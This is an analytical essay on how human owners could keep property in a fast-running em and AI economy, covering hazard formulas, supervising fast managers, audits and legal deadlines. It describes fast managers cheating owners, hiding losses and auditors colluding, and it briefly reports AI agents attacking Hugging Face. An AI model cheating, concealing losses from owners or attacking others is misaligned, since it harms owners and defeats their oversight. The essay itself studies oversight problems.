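The historical rates of loss, such as 0.2% to 0.3% a year for endowments, come from societies where owners and managers lived at the same speed. Applying them to a fast economy requires an assumption about how much of the risk would speed up. That assumption can change an owner's estimated chance of keeping her property for a year from 95% to less than 1%.

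### The survival formula

If a claim faces a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it still exists after t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, a claim has a 61% chance of lasting a century.

For a fast economy, the hazard needs two parts. Earthquakes follow the calendar, and so, roughly, do wars that humans start among themselves. Other dangers may depend on how much the people in charge have lived through: leaders retire, their successors forget old promises, and lawyers find new ways round old deeds. The formula becomes

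S(t) = exp(−(h_c + φ·k·h_s)t)

- t is the number of calendar years.
- h_c is the yearly chance of losing the claim to dangers that follow the calendar.
- h_s is the yearly chance of losing it to politics, legal invention and changes of leadership, in a society where everyone lives at the same speed.
- k is the speed-up factor.
- φ, the pass-through share, is the part of h_s that speeds up with the fast minds.

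If φ is 1, each subjective year is as dangerous to the owner as an ordinary year of human history. If φ is 0.1 and k is 1,000, a calendar year carries the political risk of a century. (The part of h_s that doesn't speed up belongs in h_c, but leaving it out changes the figures below by less than two percentage points.)

Economists and lawyers have no established quantity like φ. The closest precedent for the formula is Caplan's calculation at Econlib, which in effect sets φ to 1. His 0.5% risk is per generation, however, which is 0.02% a year if a generation lasts 25 years.

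### One calendar year at k = 1,000

The table gives the chance that a claim survives one calendar year, with h_c set to zero.

| Hazard per subjective year (h_s) | φ = 1 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 2% | practically zero | 14% | 82% |

Cutting φ from 1 to 0.1 helps an owner far more than cutting h_s from 2% to 0.5%. With h_s at 0.5%, she has an even chance of keeping her claim for the year if φ is about 0.14.

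Most retirements last much longer than a year, though. With h_s at 0.5% and φ at 0.01, a claim has a 95% chance of surviving one year but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. For an even chance of surviving fifty years, φ would have to be below 0.003. Hanson expects the em era to end after a year or two, and nobody knows whether the risk would then rise or fall.

### Owners who slow down even further

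Alexander's thrifty retiree is an em who lives on a $10 bond and runs at a thousandth of human speed. In Slate Star Codex, Alexander supposes that some fast minds live through a week every second, which is about 600,000 times human speed. Two minutes of the retiree's life take 33 calendar hours, and the fast minds live through about 2,300 years in that time. Alexander jokes that a war will kill the retiree within a couple of its own minutes. That would take only one such war every couple of thousand subjective years, a hazard of about 0.04% per subjective year, which is hardly pessimistic by the standards of human history.

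At k = 1,000, the same 33 hours contain less than four subjective years, and the retiree would probably last longer. If h_s is 0.5% and φ is 1, half of all claims fail within 51 calendar days, which the retiree experiences as about 73 minutes. An em running at the slowest speed Hanson thinks worthwhile, about one ten-billionth of human speed, would experience less than half a millisecond in that time.

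Hanson accepts this point. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he writes that slow retirees are "literally closer subjectively to dying soon due to civilization instability". Slowing down doesn't change the risk per calendar year, but the retiree experiences less time before a loss. Growth also seems faster, since an economy that doubles every month doubles every 44 minutes of the retiree's subjective time.

### When growth outruns loss

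With monthly doubling, a claim that survives a calendar year and keeps pace with the economy is worth 4,096 times as much at the end. Expected wealth, which averages over the cases where the owner keeps everything and those where she loses everything, grows by a factor of

4,096 × exp(−φ·k·h_s)

At k = 1,000 and φ = 1, this is above 1 only if the hazard per subjective year is below about 0.83%, the break-even hazard at which growth offsets the risk of loss. More generally, expected wealth grows if the half-life of the claim is longer than the doubling time of the economy. If the economy doubled once a year and everything else stayed the same, the break-even hazard would be only 0.07%, and most of the historical endowments had a higher hazard than that.

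| Hazard per subjective year (h_s) | φ = 1 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27.6 times | about 2,500 times | about 3,900 times |
| 2% | almost nothing | about 550 times | about 3,350 times |

The first figure in this table is odd because expected wealth rises about 27-fold in a year, although the owner keeps anything in only 0.7% of cases. Suppose 1,000 people each start with $100,000, or $100 million in total. After a year, about seven have $410 million each and the other 993 have nothing. Their total wealth has risen to about $2.8 billion, but the median owner lost everything in the seventh or eighth week.

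The LessWrong post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes a similar argument by Hanson about very long investments. A return of 2% a year for 12,000 years multiplies the original sum by about a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros), even after allowing for a 999-in-1,000 chance that nobody exists to receive it. At k = 1,000, those 12,000 subjective years would take twelve calendar years.

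One commenter objected that Hanson had compounded the growth but not the risk. With a 0.01% yearly chance of total loss, the money has about a 30% chance of lasting 12,000 years. With a 1% yearly chance, that falls to about 4 × 10^−53. Expected wealth still rises at the 1% risk, because each year multiplies it by 1.02 × 0.99, which is slightly more than 1. Another commenter noticed this and thought it came close to Pascal's mugging, a philosophical puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates every other consideration.

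That is a good reason for a retired human to ignore expected wealth, but she might still benefit from it by pooling. If the losses were independent, the 1,000 owners could agree to share whatever survived, and each would end the year with around 27 times what she started with. They would need to trust the winners to pay and the fast courts to enforce the agreement.

The 27-fold gain also assumes that owners who keep their claims keep their share of the economy. If they lose 10% of that share with each doubling, expected wealth rises only about eightfold. If they lose 25%, expected wealth falls by about an eighth. The gain also could not continue indefinitely. If growth stopped after 44 doublings, roughly the limit that the Sun's energy allows, but the hazard continued, expected wealth would drop below its initial value about six years after the start.

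### Hazards that fall with age

If the hazard is constant, a claim that has lasted nine hundred years is as likely to fail in the next year as one that has lasted a week. A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* doubted this, reasoning that money which had lasted 11,000 years would be more likely than new money to last another thousand. If custom makes old claims safer, or weak claims fail first, the formula underestimates the chance that a claim survives over the long run.

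At a constant hazard of 0.5% per subjective year, 61% of claims survive the first hundred subjective years and 0.7% survive a thousand. If the hazard is instead inversely proportional to the square root of a claim's age, and the same 61% survive the first hundred years, about 21% survive a thousand.

Uncertainty about φ has a similar effect. Suppose an owner thinks φ is equally likely to be 1, 0.1 or 0.01, and takes h_s to be 0.5%. Averaging the three survival chances gives 52% for the first year. Averaging φ before using the formula would give 16%, which is wrong because only one of the three values is true. If her claim survives the first year, she can nearly rule out φ = 1, and her estimate of its chance of surviving the second year rises to 81%. Another commenter in the thread defended Hanson using a related argument by the economist Martin Weitzman about uncertain interest rates, saying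 that most of the expected value comes from the possibility that loss rates are very low.

The hazard could also rise, because the institutions honouring old human titles would be new when the em era began, and the ems running those institutions might soon lose their personal ties to humans. If that happened quickly, owners could infer little about the second month from a calm first month.

### Partial losses

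The formula counts every failure as a total loss, but governments and debtors more often take only part of an owner's property. In a fast-growing economy, keeping even a small part makes a great difference.

Suppose two economies both double every month, with k = 1,000 and φ = 1. Each subjective year, owners in the first have a 0.5% chance of losing everything, and owners in the second have a 1% chance of losing half their wealth. Expected wealth grows 27.6-fold over a calendar year in both, but more than 99% of owners in the first economy end the year with nothing. In the second, an owner's wealth would grow 4,096-fold without losses. The typical owner suffers ten losses, which reduce her wealth to 1/1,024 of that, so she ends the year with four times what she started with. About one in five owners in the second economy ends the year poorer.

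The typical owner in the second economy still has only a thousandth of her original share, so she could afford far less land than before. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that humans' fraction of income falls slowly, which is closer to steady dilution than to a series of halvings.

### When many owners lose at once

The pooling agreement works only if owners lose their claims separately. If one statute can cancel every human title, either all 1,000 owners keep their property or none do. Each owner's chance of keeping theirs is still 0.7%, but there is now a 99.3% chance that nobody has anything to share.

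Spreading property across jurisdictions would help if their laws changed independently and φ were fairly low. With h_s at 0.5% and φ at 0.1, an owner with claims in ten independent jurisdictions has less than one chance in ten thousand of losing all of them within a calendar year, but with φ at 1, the chance is 93%. The laws are also unlikely to change independently when governments copy one another or one war affects them all, as in the European land seizures.

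Correlated losses also make it hard to estimate survival rates from history. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, imagines a region where waves of expropriation, perhaps from conquest, arrive at random with a 0.5% chance each year. A waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. (The same calculation gives the 0.7% for a human owner over one calendar year, since she lives through a thousand subjective years of risk.) If someone split a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs, and a historian later found that none had survived the millennium, he might conclude that the survival rate was less than one in a billion. He would be wrong by a factor of millions, because a single conquest could have destroyed all of them.

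Trammell was answering Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had cited the many failed waqfs as evidence against very long investments. Branwen replied in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* that he couldn't see the relevance, because real waqfs had separate managers, endowments and tasks. He wrote that some correlation would widen the margin of error, "but the percentage is what it is". Trammell responded that he had never suggested that real waqfs were fragments of one fund, only that having no survivors was compatible with a fairly low yearly hazard.

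Trammell is right about the statistics. If the Islamic world had contained twenty regions, each with an independent 0.5% annual risk of conquest, there would be an 87% chance that none of their waqfs lasted a thousand years. A total lack of survivors would be strong evidence against the 0.5% figure only if there were at least about 440 such regions. But this should not reassure a founder much, because a waqf facing a 0.5% annual risk has a more than 99% chance of being destroyed within a millennium, whether or not its neighbours' waqfs are destroyed too.

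Branwen also argued that large fortunes attract predators, and gave the English church as an example. Trammell disputed that the risk rises with size, apparently pointing to pogroms against people with little property. If an owner merely keeps pace with a fast economy, her risk probably depends on her relative wealth. She becomes 4,096 times richer, but so does everyone around her, so she is no more tempting a target than before. Humans as a class are in a different position because they would own almost everything at the start.

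### Whether political risk speeds up with the minds

The main argument for a φ near 1 is that institutions are made of people. An old promise weakens when the officials who made it retire, and each new government brings another chance of repeal. Legal invention depends on thinking, which fast minds do faster. Alexander, explaining why Hanson expects the em era to be so short, writes that most of the interesting political and economic activity would happen "at em timescales". If a thousand years of politics can end the era in one calendar year, property law is unlikely to stay the same throughout.

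The owner's risk can also rise sharply when only a small part of the hazard speeds up. Suppose that nine-tenths of a 0.5% hazard comes from wars and disasters that don't speed up with the economy, and one-tenth comes from changes of leadership that speed up fully. Then φ is 0.1, and the owner has about a 40% chance of losing her claim within the year.

On the other hand, events outside politics may be needed to prompt a seizure of property. Henry VIII and Muhammad Ali both wanted money, in Muhammad Ali's case for an army. If building ships and power stations and growing crops still take calendar months, fast politicians may go many subjective decades between such events. They may not even have successors, because an em can stay in office, or slow down and keep its memories, for far longer than a human career. One commenter in the LessWrong thread imagined a stable world government "run by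 patient immortals", or an automated legal system built to resist change, either of which could make expropriation very rare. Branwen replied that it was even easier to describe scenarios in which the risk spikes.

Hanson also seems to need a low φ. He defended his book's focus on ems by telling Caplan that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan found this bizarre, since those humans become extremely rich almost overnight. Hanson's claim could still be true of their legal position, but only if most em politics did not affect it.

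Caplan's own forecast also implies a low φ. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan thinks ems would always remain slaves and own nothing, while humans held all the wealth. Humans would then presumably write the property laws at human speed. Caplan derives his high figure for expropriation from Hanson's premises, which Caplan rejects, so the figure is not evidence that he thinks φ is near 1.

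The doubling time of the world economy fell about sixtyfold between the farming era and the industrial era. If the risk of seizure had risen in proportion, the English monasteries' 0.26% annual risk would have become about 16%. The twentieth-century figures for stock markets and large estates are between 0.07% and 0.5%. These are different kinds of property, and better laws may have hidden some increase, but this rough comparison gives little support to the idea that faster growth alone raises the risk of seizure proportionally. That weakens the case for middle values of φ, such as the 0.18 that results if property law keeps pace with an economy that doubles monthly.

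The historical record can't distinguish a φ near 1 from a φ near 0, because human minds have always run at the same speed. When a generation always takes about 25 years, a risk that follows the calendar looks the same as one that follows generations. Nobody has measured φ, and even records from a single fast economy would give only the product of φ and h_s. To separate the two, researchers would need to count failed claims in at least two populations that run at different speeds under similar laws, such as a city of kilo-ems and a city of ems running at human speed.

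## Supervising managers who act thousands of times faster

Even without a war or a new law, an owner can lose her property if its manager cheats her, makes a mistake or gradually stops caring what she wanted. She can usually stop this once she knows about it. But a manager running at k = 1,000 can carry on for many subjective years in the calendar time she takes to find out.

### From an act to its correction

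Suppose a manager sells one of the owner's buildings to a friend for half its value. Before the owner can prevent another such sale, somebody has to record this one, and she has to notice the record, realize that the price was too low and decide what to do. Her decision then has to take effect, for example when her bank blocks the manager's access. The table gives illustrative delays for a fairly careful owner who reads a report every month.

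| Step | Calendar delay | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded: the sale enters the accounts | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Noticed: the owner reads the next report | 15 days on average | 41 years |
| Understood: her accountant explains the price | 3 days | 8 years |
| Decided: she takes advice and sleeps on it | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Answered: the bank blocks the manager | 1 day | 2.7 years |
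| Total | about 20 days | about 55 years |

The owner would probably stop a manager who lives at her own speed after one or two bad sales. A fast manager who makes one bad sale per subjective year could make 55 before she stops them. The biggest problem is the monthly report, because it lets her check the manager only once every 82 subjective years. A manager who knows the reporting date can also act just after a report goes out, which extends the total delay to about 96 subjective years.

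Speeding up one step helps less than it seems to. If a live feed replaced the monthly report and the owner noticed every bad sale at once, the remaining five days would still give the manager nearly 14 subjective years. The owner would also struggle to keep up with the feed. A manager who makes one deal per subjective day makes 30,000 in a calendar month, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 83 hours. In practice the owner would read a summary, which someone much faster than her would have to write.

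These figures overstate the danger for property that changes hands slowly, such as land, but not for shares and bonds. If land deals run at only 100 times today's pace, about five and a half years' worth of them would fit into 20 days.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, had to supervise employees in India from London. Letters from India took around six months to arrive by sea, and replies took about as long to return. The directors therefore learned what their employees had done months after the fact. An owner who checked on a manager at k = 1,000 after a night's sleep would be about as far behind as the directors were.

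The servants used Company ships, warehouses and contacts to trade for themselves. Some also took large presents from Indian rulers. In 1764 the directors ordered them to sign covenants against accepting such presents, and the orders reached Calcutta in January 1765. The nawab of Bengal died the next month. Before signing the covenants, members of the Calcutta council took presents worth about £140,000 from his successor and the new ministers. They already had the money when Robert Clive, whom the directors had sent to restore discipline, arrived in May.

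The Company nevertheless traded for more than two centuries and usually paid its shareholders a dividend, so its supervision must have worked to some extent. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, credits the Company's practice of letting servants trade on their own account and its power to dismiss them. Salaries and the bonds that recruits posted had little effect.

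The freedom to trade and the threat of dismissal depended on each other. A junior clerk's salary in the early eighteenth century was about £5 a year, which nobody would have minded losing. The right to trade between Asian ports under the Company's protection could make him rich, and he lost that right if the directors dismissed him. A servant with many profitable years ahead had a reason not to steal so much that the directors would dismiss him.

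Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, add that freedom at work can strengthen incentives when people care about their reputations, and can discourage less able people from applying. On this view, private trade partly substituted for supervision, even though it looked like a failure of supervision. They use the same theory to explain how American universities employ their teachers.

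The threat of dismissal would be weaker against a fast manager, because so much of its career would be over before the owner acted. A Company servant with fifteen good years left would still lose 90% of them if dismissal took eighteen months. Hanson assumes that an em's career lasts a subjective century. An em with all of that century ahead would lose 45% of it if the owner took 55 subjective years to respond. If the em timed the theft to gain 96 subjective years before its dismissal, it would lose only 4%. To put 90% of the em's career at risk, as the Company did with its servant, the owner would have to notice the theft and dismiss the em within about three and a half calendar days.

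The Company's merchants could also watch each other. In its early trading posts they had to live, eat and work under one roof, so each knew a good deal about what the others were doing. In the personnel records of the rival Dutch company, which cover more than half a million seafarers, monitoring appears to have reduced desertion when private trade stayed subordinate to the company's chain of command, while social bonds appear to have done more to reduce it when the company put private trade first. Fast managers could also watch each other at their own speed. But such knowledge didn't help the directors in 1765, because the members of the Calcutta council, who knew exactly what their colleagues were taking, were all taking it themselves.

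### Foundations after their donors die

A charitable foundation loses its most interested supervisor when its last donor dies. Galle measured what happens next in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021). He used a directory of large American foundations that lists each foundation's donors and whether they are alive. His data covered 6,194 foundations between 1960 and 1998, with 29,086 yearly observations.

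Foundations without living donors differ from others in many ways. For example, they are usually older. Galle therefore compared each foundation before and after its last donor died, and controlled for its age, its assets, the year and trends in its state. The date of a death is close to random, so a gradual shift in the foundation's mission or staff is unlikely to explain an abrupt change around that date.

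Overhead, the share of total spending that doesn't go to grants, rose by about 12% after the last death (95% confidence interval: 3.8% to 20.8%). The average share was 16.5%, so the increase is about two percentage points. Grants as a share of assets fell by about 7%, from an average of 9.1%, and drifted down towards the legal minimum of roughly 5% over the following years. A fall in grants would by itself raise the overhead share, so Galle checked administrative spending separately and found that it had also risen, by around 14%.

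Galle found no clear change in overhead when a foundation went from two living donors to one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable change. In a smaller set of foundations with fuller financial records, the last donor's death raised overhead by about 23%, while the effect on grants was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Galle reads higher overhead and slower spending as signs that managers had begun to run the foundations for their own comfort and security. Slower spending could instead reflect some managers' sincere wish to save for future needs.

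Two percentage points is a small change, and most founders would probably accept it in exchange for a foundation that outlives them. But the foundations still had boards, tax inspectors and a legal duty to spend, all of which worked at the managers' speed. Galle's figures measure the effect of losing one supervisor while the others remain.

Even this small increase could matter if it recurred every subjective year. A rough calculation from Galle's averages puts the foundations' administration costs at 1.8% of their assets a year, so a 14% rise adds about 0.25%. At k = 1,000, an extra 0.25% per subjective year would take nearly a fifth of a fund before the owner read her first monthly report, and 92% of it within a calendar year. Competition might prevent this, since ems in Hanson's scenario work for little more than the cost of their hardware. But the owner may not realise that she needs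 a cheaper manager, because if the economy doubled during that first month and the fund grew with it, she would be 63% richer even after the charge.

Owners also miss information that is already public. Galle and David Walker found that donations to American universities fell after their presidents appeared on a published list of the ten best paid, and that those presidents' pay then grew more slowly. Donors could already have found the salaries in tax filings, but most apparently hadn't looked before the list was published.

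### Losses in minutes

Stock-trading programs already act far faster than their owners can. Their two best-known failures show how long competent people take to respond, even when they are at their desks and their own money is at stake. However, these programs are much simpler than an em or an AI agent, and both failures were accidents.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, an American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%.

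At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. No human could have noticed the problem, understood it and chosen a response that quickly. The exchange had chosen this response when it wrote the rule that triggered the pause.

The disturbance had already spread to individual shares. Some briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades. American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. In 2015, nearly five years after the crash, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

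By 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers. A technician had missed the eighth, which still contained an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on. When the market opened at 9:30 that day, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking how many it had already filled.

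Well before that, starting at 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old program, but the emails weren't designed as warnings and staff didn't act on them. After trading began, the engineers noticed a problem but misjudged its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old program too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and it lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks. Outside investors rescued Knight within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

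If Knight could have noticed the fault only in a monthly report, it would have gone bankrupt on the first morning. An owner with a fast manager might not have even the clear signal that Knight's engineers had, because a manager who wants to hide a loss can work out how to do it.

AI companies also take time to find out what their own systems have done. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out. For a manager at k = 1,000, nine days is about 25 subjective years.

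### How much people can review

AI has recently made programming much faster, but people still review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

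The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The company responded mostly by moving the review work to software.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

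The share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. The number of reviewers rose by half, so each one commented on only slightly more pull requests than before, on average. He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that the reviewer approved without a comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to do a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing.

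If that amount stayed fixed and the volume of work rose a thousandfold, the share that received a written comment would fall from 39% to about 0.04%. An owner would need a thousand times as many reviewers to keep up.

The company's code did not obviously get worse. Engineers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good at it. But both measures cover short periods and would miss many faults. The evidence also comes from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, whose engineers had no reason to think the AI tools were trying to deceive them. An owner with a dishonest manager needs reviewers who look for trouble even when the results seem fine.

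People check less when they trust the source, and the error rate they are given can change how much they check. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on the time that AI saves, describes an experiment where reviewers had to check drafts, 30% of which had errors, before the drafts went to a client. When the instructions gave the true error rate, reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the instructions put it at 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases.

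In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviews let the wrong figure through only when they hadn't looked up a line that exposed it. This misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes later, based on the 600 minutes per mistake set in the prompt. A prompt that states how much time is at stake differs from an ordinary office, so this is only indirect evidence about how human owners would behave.

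### Supervising without watching

Owners can keep a manager honest without watching it in real time. They can audit its records afterwards, hold a bond that it forfeits if it cheats, or pay it in a way that makes cheating unprofitable. The manager's speed matters less for these methods than for real-time monitoring.

Suppose 1% of a manager's 30,000 monthly deals are crooked. An auditor who checks 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one crooked deal, because the chance that all 300 are clean is about 0.99^300, or 5%. If the manager had made 30 million deals with the same share crooked, 300 checks would still be enough. *Counting the Bandages* proposes a similar rule for deciding when to stop reviewing a kind of work. If the highest acceptable error rate is q, reviewing should stop only after about 3/q audits have found no errors, which means 300 audits for a limit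 of 1%.

Random audits work well against a manager who cheats often. But if a single deal out of the 30,000 gives away the whole fund, 300 checks have only a 1% chance of including it. A clean audit also covers only past behavior, and a manager who passed one a month ago has since had 82 subjective years to change.

A bond deters theft if the manager expects to lose more by stealing than it gains. If it could steal $100,000 and has an even chance of getting caught, the bond must exceed $200,000. But a manager with 55 subjective years before anyone stops it could perhaps take the entire fund. It would then have to post a bond worth more than the fund, and few managers that rich would want the job. Bonds are more practical when the manager can reach only a small part of the fund between audits. They also have to grow with the fund. If the fund grows with an economy that doubles every month,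 a bond fixed in dollars that matched the fund in January would cover 1/4,096 of it a year later.

Paying the manager a share of the fund's gains makes it work harder but does little to deter theft. A manager that receives 10% of the gains loses only ten cents of pay for each dollar it steals. It may also take reckless risks, since it shares the gains but bears none of the losses. Making the job too valuable to lose, as the East India Company did, deters theft better, provided the owner can dismiss the manager while much of its career is still ahead.

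All these methods work only if finding out later is good enough. It was for many investors in 2010, because the exchanges cancelled the worst trades, but Knight had to keep most of its trades in 2012. Buyers of English monastic land kept it even after a Catholic queen came to the throne. If a manager sells a field and the buyer builds on it and resells it, a successful audit may give the owner only a claim against a manager with no money. The threat of a lawsuit can still help beforehand. In earlier work, Galle found that overhead and executive pay at foundations fell by 5% to 10% when states let donors sue, although other parts of the same laws may have caused the fall.

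A human auditor has as much trouble as the owner understanding what a fast manager has done, and the manager has had decades of subjective time to prepare its records. A fast auditor, or an AI trustee acting for the owner, could keep up, but the owner would then need a way to supervise it. If its reasoning is as hard for her to follow as the manager's, she can't easily tell whether it is careful, lazy or colluding with the manager.

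Hiring several auditors helps if they make different mistakes. If three auditors each miss 10% of frauds and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in a thousand, but three copies of the same AI might all miss the same 10%. The owner could test them by planting errors in the accounts and counting how many they find, but *Counting the Bandages* warns that this test can make reviewers look better at finding errors than they are.

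## Legal deadlines, notices and lawsuits when one party lives faster

An owner who discovers that her manager has cheated her can sue, but legislators and judges set the deadlines for lawsuits assuming that everybody lives at the same speed. If one party lives at k = 1,000, a court has to decide whose years to count.

### Deadlines in two kinds of time

Some legal waiting periods give an owner warning before she loses something. According to Nolo's *120-Day Foreclosure Prohibition*, a company that collects mortgage payments in the United States can't start foreclosure, the process of seizing and selling a borrower's home, until the payments are more than 120 days late. Other periods limit how long a person has to respond. A defendant in an American federal court usually has 21 days to answer a lawsuit. If she misses that deadline, the other side can ask for a default judgment and win without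 a trial.

The longest legal time limits settle old questions about claims and ownership. New York gives people six years to sue over a broken contract. Under its adverse possession rule, someone who openly occupies another person's land without permission can become its owner after ten years. In California, banks must hand an account to the state after three years without any sign of the owner. The owner can reclaim the money later but may miss out on what it would have earned.

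| Rule | Present length | Fast party's wait if the length stays the same | Human's time if the length becomes subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before foreclosure (US) | 120 days | 329 years | 2.9 hours |
| Answer to a lawsuit (US federal courts) | 21 days | 57 years | 30 minutes |
| Limit for suing over a contract (New York) | 6 years | 6,000 years | 2.2 days |
| Adverse possession (New York) | 10 years | 10,000 years | 3.7 days |
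| Transfer of a dormant account (California) | 3 years | 3,000 years | 26 hours |

If an em runs a thousand times faster than a human, a thirty-day notice measured in em time gives the human 43 minutes to respond. A court could instead give each side its own clock, so that a human has thirty days to reply and an em has 43 minutes. But the em would still wait up to 82 years, in its own time, for the human's reply.

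### Calendar deadlines and the exit to private courts

If legislators don't change these periods, human owners keep their present protection. A firm of kilo-ems that filled a human's empty warehouse with computers would have to occupy it for 10,000 of the firm's own years before gaining title.

The same rules would burden fast parties too. A kilo-em that bought a business could face a lawsuit over a contract broken 5,000 subjective years earlier. Fast parties would therefore have good reason to settle their disputes elsewhere. Medieval English fairs had their own courts, called piepowder courts, for a similar reason. They often decided cases within a day or two, before the travelling traders left for the next fair.

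The modern equivalent is arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private judge's decision and public courts enforce it. AAA-ICDR (2025), the largest American arbitration provider, now offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and issues the final decision.

So far this has not made arbitration much faster. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that early tests cut the time by 20% to 25%, so the process is at most 1.33 times as fast. The timetable is part of the reason. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the party answering the claim has ten business days to respond, and three rounds of submissions follow at ten-day intervals. That is about six weeks, or 120 years at k = 1,000, before the AI drafts anything.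 Two fast parties could agree to drop those intervals. Disputes that need live witnesses would be harder to speed up, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the AAA currently considers its system unsuitable for them.

Public courts can also insist on human judgment. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because he had relied on legal authorities that an AI tool had invented. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and reads the ruling as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the outcome. However, Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. An award might therefore be more likely to stand if the parties knowingly chose an AI arbitrator,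 at least where the law permits one. French law requires human arbitrators in domestic cases.

The Quebec ruling's treatment of time limits matters more to slow owners. The arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars because it missed a deadline. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court thought the contract's 90-day notice period was valid and did not change the legal limitation period. So contracts can impose shorter deadlines even if the statute stays the same. A human who accepted a fast firm's standard terms might agree to complain within 90 of the firm's subjective days, or 2.2 hours of human time. A court could refuse to enforce such a term as unfair.

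Private courts bind only the people who agree to use them. If two ems arbitrate over who owns a human's field, the result doesn't affect her title. She is more exposed if a fast firm owes her money. Its other creditors could win a private award within a subjective year, about nine hours of human time, and collect before she finds a lawyer.

None of this requires AI to have legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny personhood to AI, but a company is already a legal person and can sign an arbitration agreement whether humans or AI agents run it. If legislators adopted Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs make contracts and hold property, more fast parties could sue and be sued in their own names. That would put more pressure on the deadlines but would not determine whether they follow the fast party's pace or the slow party's.

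### Deadlines rewritten in subjective time

Suppose legislators keep the number of days in each rule but count them in the subjective time of kilo-ems. Somebody serves a lawsuit on a human landlord at eleven at night. Her 21 days to answer run out at half past eleven, and the court enters a default judgment. Federal courts can set aside such a judgment if she had a good excuse for missing the deadline, but she normally has to ask within a year. Counted in subjective time, that year ends at about a quarter past eight the next morning.

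Adverse possession would also become dangerous. If an em firm moved into a human owner's warehouse on Thursday evening, it would own the building by noon on Monday.

American constitutional law gives her a good argument against such rules. In a 1950 case about the beneficiaries of a trust fund, the Supreme Court held that notice must be likely to reach the people affected and give them a reasonable time to appear. A judge could hardly call 43 minutes reasonable for a human. This argument helps her only as long as the courts that hear her case still follow the precedent.

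Legislatures could also leave the statutes alone and let judges adapt them case by case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends this approach to new technology in general, because legislators forecast badly and early regulation has hidden drawbacks. But judge-made law changes slowly, partly because judges and lawyers work slowly. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) predicts that cheaper legal work could make precedent shift faster in some areas even now. If fast judges heard fast appeals, a line of decisions that now takes a century to develop could develop in five weeks.

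### One dispute under both rules

Suppose a human rents a warehouse to a firm run by kilo-ems. The firm owes her $100,000 on 1 March and doesn't pay. The lease requires her to give thirty days' notice before she can sue. With present deadlines and a human court that decides within a year, the case might go like this.

| Stage | Days since the breach | Firm's subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| She notices the missing payment | 10 | 27 years |
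| Her thirty-day notice runs out | 40 | 110 years |
| Her lawyer files and serves the lawsuit | 45 | 123 years |
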